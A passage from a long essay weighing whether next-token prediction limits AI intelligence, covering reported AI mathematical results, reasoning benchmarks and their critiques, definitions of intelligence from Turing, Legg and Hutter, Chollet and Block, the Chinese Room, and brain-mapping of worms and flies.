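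Mathematicians build on published results too. Lean can reject a bad step, but somebody still has to think of a good one, and the olympiad models won gold without a proof checker. Lean matters more for reliability. Aaronson notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate so far, while several results without one didn't survive scrutiny. Models evidently still produce convincing proofs that are wrong.

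Marcus also predicted in 2024 that methods relying on automatic checking would help more in mathematics than elsewhere, and he says this has happened. His conclusion looks sound, because a medical or business decision has no equivalent of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, likewise considers it possible that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems while struggling to plan a wedding. Marcus compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and could do little else. The comparison goes too far, because models in the Claude family also write programs and summarise documents.

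Another of his predictions looks less safe. In May 2022, he listed five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029, including turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Claude and Alpöge have now formalised an argument that runs to more than 250,000 pages when written out. The prediction could still hold, since "arbitrary" sets a high bar and 2029 hasn't arrived, but it would be surprising if AI still couldn't formalise ordinary published proofs by then.

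### Small changes and long puzzles

Sceptics have better evidence when a model solves a problem but fails on a version that should be no harder. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested. Newer models may do better, but the kiwi problem is now so well known that a correct answer to it proves little.

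In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), another Apple group that included some of the same researchers gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules, including the Towers of Hanoi. The models did well on medium-sized puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size, they wrote less intermediate text, although they had room for more. They did no better when the prompt contained a correct procedure for solving the puzzle.

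Critics found serious faults in the tests. Alex Lawsen pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models were marked as failing them. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, and listing them all could exceed the permitted length of an answer. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves, models wrote one that worked.

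The length limit doesn't explain all the failures, because the models also failed with ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves and fit easily within the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles with better methods. Once the impossible river-crossing puzzles were removed, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers, but they still had trouble with the Towers of Hanoi at around eight disks. These models could describe a procedure but not carry it out reliably for hundreds of steps, which is also true of most people without paper. Meyerson and colleagues later completed a million moves by giving each move to a fresh run and taking votes.

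Models were still brittle in 2026. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written before the autumn's mathematical results, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite medical tests in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed key information from the questions, but their answers became unstable when the questions changed slightly. In another comparison, models rated the reliability of news sources much as people did, but were confident when people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Claude made a similar mistake about itself. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a Riemann proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, when the proof may already have existed.

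### When the test is in the training data

The medical result suggests that some models recognised the questions. This can happen because of contamination, which is when test questions or close copies appear in the training text. To measure its effect, Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of a popular test (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models showed little or no drop.

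Gilestro accepts that a particular complaint about contamination can be valid, but objects when critics use contamination to dismiss every success. A student who passes an exam after studying similar problems has learned something, and critics who discount a model's success because it trained on similar problems should explain why the model is different. The complaint is also weak against proofs of open problems, because those problems had no published answers.

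Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she recommends methods that psychologists developed to study babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reached an answer.

### Cleverness without intelligence

The mathematician Terence Tao has proposed a description that fits both the successes and the failures. In a December 2025 post on Mastodon, he doubted that current tools could reach real general intelligence, but wrote that "artificial general cleverness" was becoming a reality. He uses the term for the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems with somewhat ad hoc methods, which may involve chance, brute-force computation or tricks from the training data. These methods often go wrong, so they work best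 with strict checking. Tao thinks cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people but much less so in AI. He compares the effect to a magic trick, which is less impressive once one knows how it works.

Ten thousand agents and a proof checker fit this description well. So do the earlier solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems, which Tao thinks came mostly from rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues. The Riemann proof is a harder case, partly because of the kind of problem involved. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Williams, Tao said mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge describes a connection of that kind. Marcus replies that nobody has yet extracted a new technique from the proof, and Williams thinks it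 is too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains one.

Tao's distinction is about how a system solves problems, not which problems will remain unsolved, so someone can fully accept it and still reject the claim about limits.

### What a mechanism can predict

The predictions that failed were based on a very general description, such as "trained only on text", and on the assumption that the text lacked the necessary information or that a model had no way to extract it. Bender and Koller thought that sums needed a link to something outside language, but GPT-3 learned to do small sums from text alone. The successful predictions were based on a specific feature, such as how software splits words or how often a fact appears, and were of errors of a certain kind, at a certain rate, rather than permanent inability.

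The failed forecasts don't show that sceptics were especially bad at forecasting, because people who had no objection to next-token prediction were surprised too. According to Häggström, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus, days before the proof, was that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. As late as August, *Scientific American* ran a story by Howlett headed *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. People also repeat the well-known failures, so a list like this one probably makes predictions from the mechanism look worse than they are.

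Most of the later successes also came from systems with more than pretraining. GPT-3's arithmetic is direct evidence against a claim about pure language models, but the olympiad medals and the Riemann proof are not, because reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and, in some cases, outside software contributed to them. Gilestro makes a similar distinction, making his strongest claims about complete systems with tools and memory and very few about base models. A sceptic can still hold that pretraining alone would never produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody has tested that, and it may be true, but a limit on base models is no reason to expect the same limit in the chatbots people use.

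## Whether intelligence depends on how the answers are produced

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence against the limit claim but not against the process claim. To defend the process claim, a sceptic needs a definition of intelligence that depends on how a system produces its answers. The best-known definitions in computer science depend on that only partly or not at all.

### Turing's imitation game

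In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a game. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the questioner is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

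In later versions of Turing's test, the questioner tries to tell the machine from a person. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for human. By Turing's standard, it makes no difference that the model wrote its messages one token at a time. Turing also allowed that a machine might fail the game and still be thinking, in a way very different from a person's.

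A machine might also pass the Turing test too easily. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by responding to key words. If someone typed "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" could trigger the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses this story to argue that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible its judges are.

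### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do without judges. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives information and acts on it. The environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Their formula is:

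Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight.

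Suppose there were only three environments:

| Environment | Length of description | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.001 | 0.079 |

The generalist scores about 80 times as high, although the specialist performs perfectly on the task that is hardest to describe. By the same reasoning, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the chess computer, below a simple program that only records which actions have led to rewards.

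The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns does well on Legg and Hutter's measure because simple environments carry the most weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weighting matters because a system that works well in a hospital gets little credit for it if describing a hospital takes a long program. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change with the programming language used to measure length, and that no computer can calculate K exactly.

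The formula doesn't refer to what happens inside the agent, so being a next-token predictor doesn't lower a model's score. But predicting text isn't enough for a high score. Legg and Hutter argue that a system which predicted dialogue extremely well could pass Turing's test, since a machine fails by writing what a person would be unlikely to write. They still prefer tests in which the agent acts, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". A base model in training is only a spectator, while a chatbot that runs code and reads the results is acting in an environment, and its score would depend on how well it does there.

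### Efficiency in learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two people with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after 50,000, they have equal skill, but the first learned more efficiently.

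Language models score poorly by Chollet's definition. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and someone who read 250 tokens a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 67,000 years to read them. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since people also learn through their senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution, and Chollet's definition accounts for both. But the objection is to the amount of text, not to next-token prediction, since a model with the same training objective would score far higher if it learned as much from a thousandth of the text.

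For Chollet, intelligence depends partly on how a system acquired its abilities, so two systems that give identical answers can differ in intelligence. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that they may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence.

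Legg and Hutter's measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly from experience, but they see no reason to count computational efficiency. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

### Block's lookup table

Block holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Before arguing against the behavioural view, he revises it to say that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He removes the judges, who can be gullible, and assumes for the sake of argument that someone can define a sensible reply. He considers what a system could say, rather than only what it does say, because a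 paralysed person or someone who plays dumb can still be intelligent.

Suppose a large team writes out every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies convincing, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores all these conversations. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each later remark, it does the same with the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, until the hour is up.

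The argument runs:

1. If intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore intelligence is not just the capacity to reply sensibly.
5. The machine's replies are as good as an intelligent person's, so what it lacks must be in how it produces them.

The argument does not depend on the test lasting an hour, because a larger table would cover a longer conversation. Block points out that people also have a limit, since few could complete a ninety-year test.

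Most of the dispute is over premise 3. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The brilliance in the man's games comes from the grandmasters. In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent even with no programmers to borrow from. If the same table had come into existence by a cosmic accident, its processing would still be so elementary that it wouldn't count as intelligent.

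Legg and Hutter accept that their measure could give such a machine a high score, and say that they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. That is reasonable for people who want to build useful machines, but their measure doesn't address whether a chatbot thinks.

The definitions therefore disagree about the table much more than they do about language models:

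| Account | Block's table | A trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | Passes | GPT-4.5 passed one version |
| Legg and Hutter | Scores high if it covers enough environments | Scores according to what it achieves |
| Chollet | Scores nothing, because programmers supplied every answer | Loses credit for its vast training text, gains it for learning new tasks quickly |
| Block | Not intelligent | Depends on its internal processing |

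### How big the table would be

Nobody could build Block's machine. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 100 tokens is:

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

There are more possible 18-token texts than atoms in the observable universe, which has roughly 10⁸⁰. A lookup table could be smaller if it stored just one reply to each remark, because its size would then depend only on what the questioner might type. But if the questioner types half of a 100-token conversation and can type anything, the table still needs about 10²³⁵ entries. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of sentences.

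Gilestro concludes that any system people could build that passed a rigorous enough test would have to be doing something more interesting than looking up answers. Block accepts the numbers but denies that they support the behavioural view. He takes that view to be about what intelligence is, so a machine that is only logically possible is enough to refute it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives the same answer in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He says the size of the table doesn't matter, because the example makes the conceptual point that an unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour. That leaves open how large such a system has to be, and Maudlin thinks language models have shown that it needn't be larger than the universe.

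Block and Maudlin are right that the table's size is no defense of the definition. But Maudlin's last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, and the table example doesn't establish that. Size also matters a lot when we judge an actual machine. If a machine small enough to exist answers an open-ended range of questions sensibly, it isn't using Block's table. To doubt its intelligence on Block's grounds, we would need another unintelligent process that gives the same answers and fits in the machine.

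The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block an amended definition, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on the internal process. He also sees a dilemma in it. If a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, a cut-down table with a few tricks might qualify. But if it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may only postpone it too.

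The first answer is correct, but the concession is small because a language model easily meets Dennett's condition. The model has the same number of weights however long the conversation gets, and in a standard transformer the work of producing each new token grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text so far. A sceptic who wants the process to include understanding or intent needs a much stronger condition.

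### Whether a trained network is a lookup table

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes, or about 10¹² bits. That is too small to store 10²³⁵ replies. Gilestro points out that the model is also too small to store its training text, which he conservatively estimates at 4 to 15 terabytes, about 30 to 100 times the size of the model.

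This rules out the model storing everything it has read and finding the right passage. It doesn't rule out memorisation of particular passages, rare facts or test questions, which certainly happens. It also doesn't show that the model understands what it kept. Gilestro mentions gzip, a common program that shrinks files by exploiting repetition and understands nothing. A model also permanently loses much of its training text, so comparing sizes can't show whether it has kept general principles or a large collection of fragments.

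Block argues that a system isn't intelligent if it produces sensible replies by applying very simple processes to an enormous memory, but he doesn't require any particular process instead. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. He thinks intelligence takes a certain richness of processing, perhaps the use of general principles for learning and solving problems, but admits that he can't say much more about it.

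He also rejects the idea that a machine's intelligence always belongs to the people who made it. If engineers gave a machine the means to learn and solve problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to the parents. The same should be true of a model and the people who wrote its training text. A chatbot that repeats a joke from a web page is passing on the writer's wit, but when it solves a problem that nobody had solved before, the answer didn't come from any writer.

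Experiments on trained networks help show whether their processing is as elementary as the table's. Block's machine does nothing like tracking an Othello board or counting the characters in a line, because it never computes anything about the subject of the conversation. His argument therefore doesn't cover trained networks, even if some of their answers, such as the memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin, are close to lookup. It leaves open whether the rest of their processing is rich enough for intelligence.

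Another of Block's machines is a better match for a next-token predictor. It is a robot whose computer holds a complete theory of your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the computer uses the theory to work out that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot gives that answer. This machine doesn't need an impossible table. Block suggests that it simulates your thinking without thinking your thoughts, though he says he hasn't fully argued for this. A sceptic could say that a model trained to predict what people write does the same thing.

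The suggestion is less convincing when the task is to solve a problem. To work out what a good mathematician would write next in a proof that nobody has found, the robot has to find the next step, which is what the mathematician would be doing. The sceptic has to assume that thinking is more like a storm, which makes nobody wet when it is simulated, than like arithmetic, which a simulated calculator really does. Feelings may well be like the storm, but it is hard to see why working things out would be.

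### The Chinese Room

In a better-known thought experiment, Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines someone in a room who knows no Chinese but has a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person uses the rules to choose which Chinese symbols to pass back. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, but the person doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

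This claim is about programs in general, so if it succeeds, it applies as much to a program that reasons in formal logic, or one that simulates every cell in a brain, as to one that predicts tokens. Anyone who uses it against language models can't also say that a different kind of program would do better. Like Bender and Koller's argument, it needs a further premise to support a conclusion about intelligence.

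According to the systems reply, the understanding belongs to the whole room, including the person, the rules and the records. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, and would still understand no Chinese. A defender of the reply can say that the person's head would then contain two systems, only one of which understands Chinese. People's intuitions about this differ, and the thought experiment provides nothing beyond those intuitions to settle the disagreement.

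Harnad, in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, accepts Searle's argument that a mindless machine could pass a test conducted only in writing. He proposes a harder test in which the machine must also act in the world as a robot and pick out the things its symbols refer to. He thinks Searle's argument doesn't work against this version, but that passing it still wouldn't guarantee a mind. Legg and Hutter are less troubled, because if understanding improves a system's performance, the system already scores higher on their measure. If understanding makes no measurable difference, they don't know how to define it.

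### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

These old arguments returned in February 2026, when Nature published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by four researchers in San Diego. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. Their main reason, quoted in Daily Nous, is that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. They want the same standard applied to machines.

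They look for breadth of ability across many fields and depth within each. Johnson describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, and the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. They judged that the leading models had reached both. The highest level, which few people reach, requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026, which came after the commentary, are at least a step towards that level, although people guided some of that work.

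Chen and colleagues also list what general intelligence doesn't need. It needn't be perfect, since people have false memories and biases, and it needn't work the way human intelligence does. It doesn't need a body, because we would consider an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio. It doesn't need goals of its own, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. They also say that slow learning doesn't count against a model, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but Chollet would say that they differ in intelligence.

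Daniel Story, a commenter on Daily Nous, noticed a problem with Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence. They define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call that requirement anthropocentric, although their own definition is based on what humans can do.

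A more basic objection is that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in people because we know so much else about them. Grzankowski (2024) makes this point in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, a reply to a Microsoft study of GPT-4. When a child correctly predicts that someone with a false belief will look in the wrong place, we can reasonably assume that the child reasons much as an adult would, because children's brains resemble adults' and share their evolutionary history. Crows resemble us less, but still to some degree. A language model has no such resemblance to us and was trained on a large part of the internet, so a test that works for children may not work for it.

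Maudlin makes a similar argument about fruit. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to identify an apple. But if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation apples, and that some of these imitations might be on the shelf, we would be right to want more evidence than a quick look.

Both arguments show that the same answer can be stronger evidence of intelligence in one case than in another, and that a higher standard for machines isn't always prejudice, but neither shows that language models lack intelligence. Grzankowski proposes looking inside the models. He thinks that simple machines lack flexibility and sensitivity to meaning, and that language models have made progress on both. In his view, their inner workings, more than their conversation, give the best reason to credit them with the beginnings of intelligence. So someone can believe that how an answer is produced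 matters and still count a next-token predictor as partly intelligent.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied to the commentary in Nature and published a longer version online. They argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, as psychologists learned long ago from studying animals. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the photographs before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the pigeons' success doesn't show abstraction or flexible reasoning beyond what they were trained to do.

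Their main example from AI is the study of news sources, and they take the models' confidence on thin evidence as a sign that the models used different criteria from people. But Gilestro says that in the same study, the six models agreed with expert ratings 85% to 97% of the time, while the people, who weren't experts, did no better than chance. He objects that the researchers treated the models' better results as an illusion of knowledge and the people's worse results as a different method.

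Both complaints can be fair, because a rater can be right more often than someone else and still be too confident when the evidence is poor. But overconfidence is a behaviour, and the researchers found it by comparing what the models and the people said. The study is a good reason to test models in several ways, but it gives little support to the view that a model that behaved well on every test would still not be intelligent.

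Quattrociocchi and colleagues also criticise people who redefine general intelligence, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the originals. That definition puts no condition on internal processes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' position is more consistent if they treat the process as evidence of how a system will behave in untested situations. Their claim would then be about reliability, and a model that proved flexible and reliable enough would satisfy them.

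### What would change a sceptic's mind

Gilestro thinks too many sceptics leave no room for such an outcome. He asks them to imagine that models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts on new problems, and to say at what point they would stop calling it mimicry. He wants their answer to describe a test that someone could in principle carry out, and that would also count as evidence of intelligence if a person or an animal passed it. They must name the test beforehand and accept the result.

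Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose poems were so accomplished that in 1772 printers refused to believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent men questioned her and confirmed that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". He based this verdict on his beliefs about Africans, so no poem could have changed it. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning.

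Gilestro doesn't think that all scepticism is like this. He lists seven objections that someone could hold after accepting all the evidence about what models do and what researchers have found inside them:

| What the sceptic says | Gilestro's assessment |
|---|---|
| A model's symbols have no causal link to perception and action | Relevant and unsettled |
| It follows the norms of language without recognising them as norms | Relevant and unsettled |
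| Training on text produces a simulator of conversation, not a speaker | Relevant and unsettled |
| Human meaning depends on having a body | Legitimate, but about meaning more than intelligence |
| Understanding comes from taking part in social life | Legitimate, but about meaning more than intelligence |
| A model has no lasting goals of its own | Fair about particular systems, but not as an objection that no system could meet |
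| Tests reward fluency and skill at taking tests | Fair about particular tests, but not as an objection to every possible test |

He criticises sceptics who say that a model lacks "real" intelligence when they mean a property that makes no difference to its behaviour or inner workings. No observation could be more likely with such a property than without it, so no evidence could show whether a model had it. His main example is Floridi's thesis.

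The complaint doesn't apply to Block, because a table and a system that solves problems differ in their inner workings, and researchers can look for that difference. It applies to Maudlin only in part. Gilestro imagines a probe from another civilisation carrying a program identical to one of our language models. He expects many people would rate its intelligence more highly than the real model's, although only its history would be different. Maudlin would probably defend them, since he thinks behaviour is better evidence of intelligence in a being that evolved than in a machine built to produce that behaviour. Gilestro agrees that history is evidence, but thinks it should count for less as researchers learn more about what a system does and how. That seems right, because we rely on an apple's history to judge what is inside it only until we can cut it open.

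The demand to name a test in advance can be too strict. Before Deep Blue, a reasonable person might have thought that world-class chess required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, and people who then changed their criterion had learned something. Gilestro allows for this and treats changing the criterion as a bad sign only when it becomes a habit.

To meet his conditions, a defender of the process claim might say that a system reasons about an unfamiliar problem if it builds an internal model of the problem, and if changing part of that model changes the answer to match. Researchers have run small versions of this test by changing networks' internal representations of the Othello board and of Texas. The consistency condition is harder to meet, because the same test would have to apply to people, and nobody can yet trace a person's answer through the brain in that much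 detail.

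## What is known about how humans think, and what that leaves open

Nobody can trace a person's answer through the brain as closely as researchers traced "Austin" through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some people cite this gap in reply to sceptics, arguing that if science can't explain how people think, nobody can say which mechanisms are enough for intelligence, and next-token prediction might be one of them. The premise about science is hard to dispute. Ganguli (2026), writing in *Daedalus*, contrasts the precise laws physicists have found for matter and energy with our grasp of the mind, where "we are only beginning to understand our mental reality". How far this supports the argument depends on what we would need to know about people to judge a machine.

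### What people use, what is necessary and what is enough

Knowing which mechanism people use to think would not establish which mechanisms are necessary or sufficient for intelligence in general. For example, people see with one large lens in each eye, but flies see with hundreds of tiny ones, so a single large lens isn't necessary for sight. It isn't sufficient either, because a camera has one but sees nothing.

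A complete account of the human brain would describe a mechanism sufficient for intelligence, because people are intelligent. But brains also control breathing and body temperature, and the account wouldn't by itself show which parts matter for intelligence. Removing parts to see what stops working would show only what the human design needs. Plucking a bird would ground it, for example, but bats fly without feathers. The account also wouldn't show whether a quite different mechanism could produce intelligence.

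In 1967, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic argument that different physical mechanisms can produce the same mental state, an idea philosophers call multiple realizability. He thought it more likely that different bodies produce pain in different ways than that pain is one particular brain state, as some philosophers held. If pain were a single brain state, an octopus or a creature from another planet could feel it only if its brain could be in the same physical and chemical state as ours. Putnam thought the various states that produce pain share a role: injury causes them, and they make the animal avoid whatever caused the injury. Turing had already allowed that machines might think by a different mechanism from ours.

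William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that such arguments describe mental states loosely and brain states in fine detail. If we ignore the differences between human and octopus hunger and call them the same state, we could describe the two brains just as loosely. We also have to choose a level of detail when comparing people with language models. If a person and a model both find the subject of a sentence before choosing the verb, they use the same mechanism in a loose description but different mechanisms in a more detailed one.

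Putnam's argument also leaves open which other mechanisms would work, and Block's lookup table suggests that some may not. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, as when "salt" brings "pepper" to mind. In an inference, by contrast, one belief supports another, as when someone who learns that it rained last night concludes that the ground is wet. In their view, reasons can alter an inference but not a mere association, which gives a way to tell the two apart. Chatbots often revise an answer when a user points out a mistake, so the proposal depends on showing that this isn't a response to reasons.

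### A worm with 302 neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a good test of how much we can learn from a map of the mechanism. It is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a map of its nervous system in 1986, after a 15-year project in which they traced neurons by hand on printed microscope images. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases chemicals that act on another. It also showed 600 electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscles.

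Forty years later, researchers still can't work out the worm's behaviour from the map. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between the wiring, the activity of the neurons and the behaviour as unresolved. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, adds that nobody knows what many of the neurons do. Researchers have a fair idea of how sensory neurons react and how motor neurons drive muscles. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* explains that they know much less about how the neurons in between jointly determine what the worm does next.

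The wiring map leaves out a lot. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. As many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, according to findings cited by Zanichelli and colleagues.

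Simulations have improved but still cover only a little of what a worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling, with signals passing from the neurons to the body but not back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, passes signals in both directions. It models 136 neurons in detail and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags as a real one does when it follows a chemical trail. Real worms also sleep, search for mates and learn which smells go with food.

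Using a method closer to a language model's, Simeon and colleagues trained general-purpose neural networks, including transformers, on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of neural activity. The predictions remained accurate for about 20 seconds. Based on how quickly errors fell with more data, they estimated that predicting nine times as far ahead would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

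Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This difference matters for reproducing a particular person, but a model could be a poor emulation and still be intelligent, because intelligence may not require a human's internal causes.

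### Fly brains and what they predict

Wiring diagrams have been more useful in the fruit fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of about 127,400 neurons built from a map of an adult fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Almost all the model's numbers came from the map and from earlier experiments. The researchers adjusted only one, the strength per synapse.

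When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube fired every time. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in one run out of 100. They also predicted which of 106 types of neuron would extend the tube, then activated the same types in living flies:

| | Tube extended | Tube did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
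| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of 106 types. Always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 92, so it is more informative that the model found 10 of the 14 types that do cause extension. Some of its errors probably arise because its neurons are silent until something activates them, so a signal that should quieten a neuron often has no activity to reduce. Others probably arise because the model omits neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* describes a model of motion detection with similar strengths and omissions.

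Realistic movement is weaker evidence than a tested prediction. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes how Tuthill and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the hybrid walked very realistically. The experiment taught them nothing about either animal. This supports the sceptic's point that matching behaviour doesn't prove a matching mechanism, but it also suggests that walking like a fly doesn't require a fly's brain.

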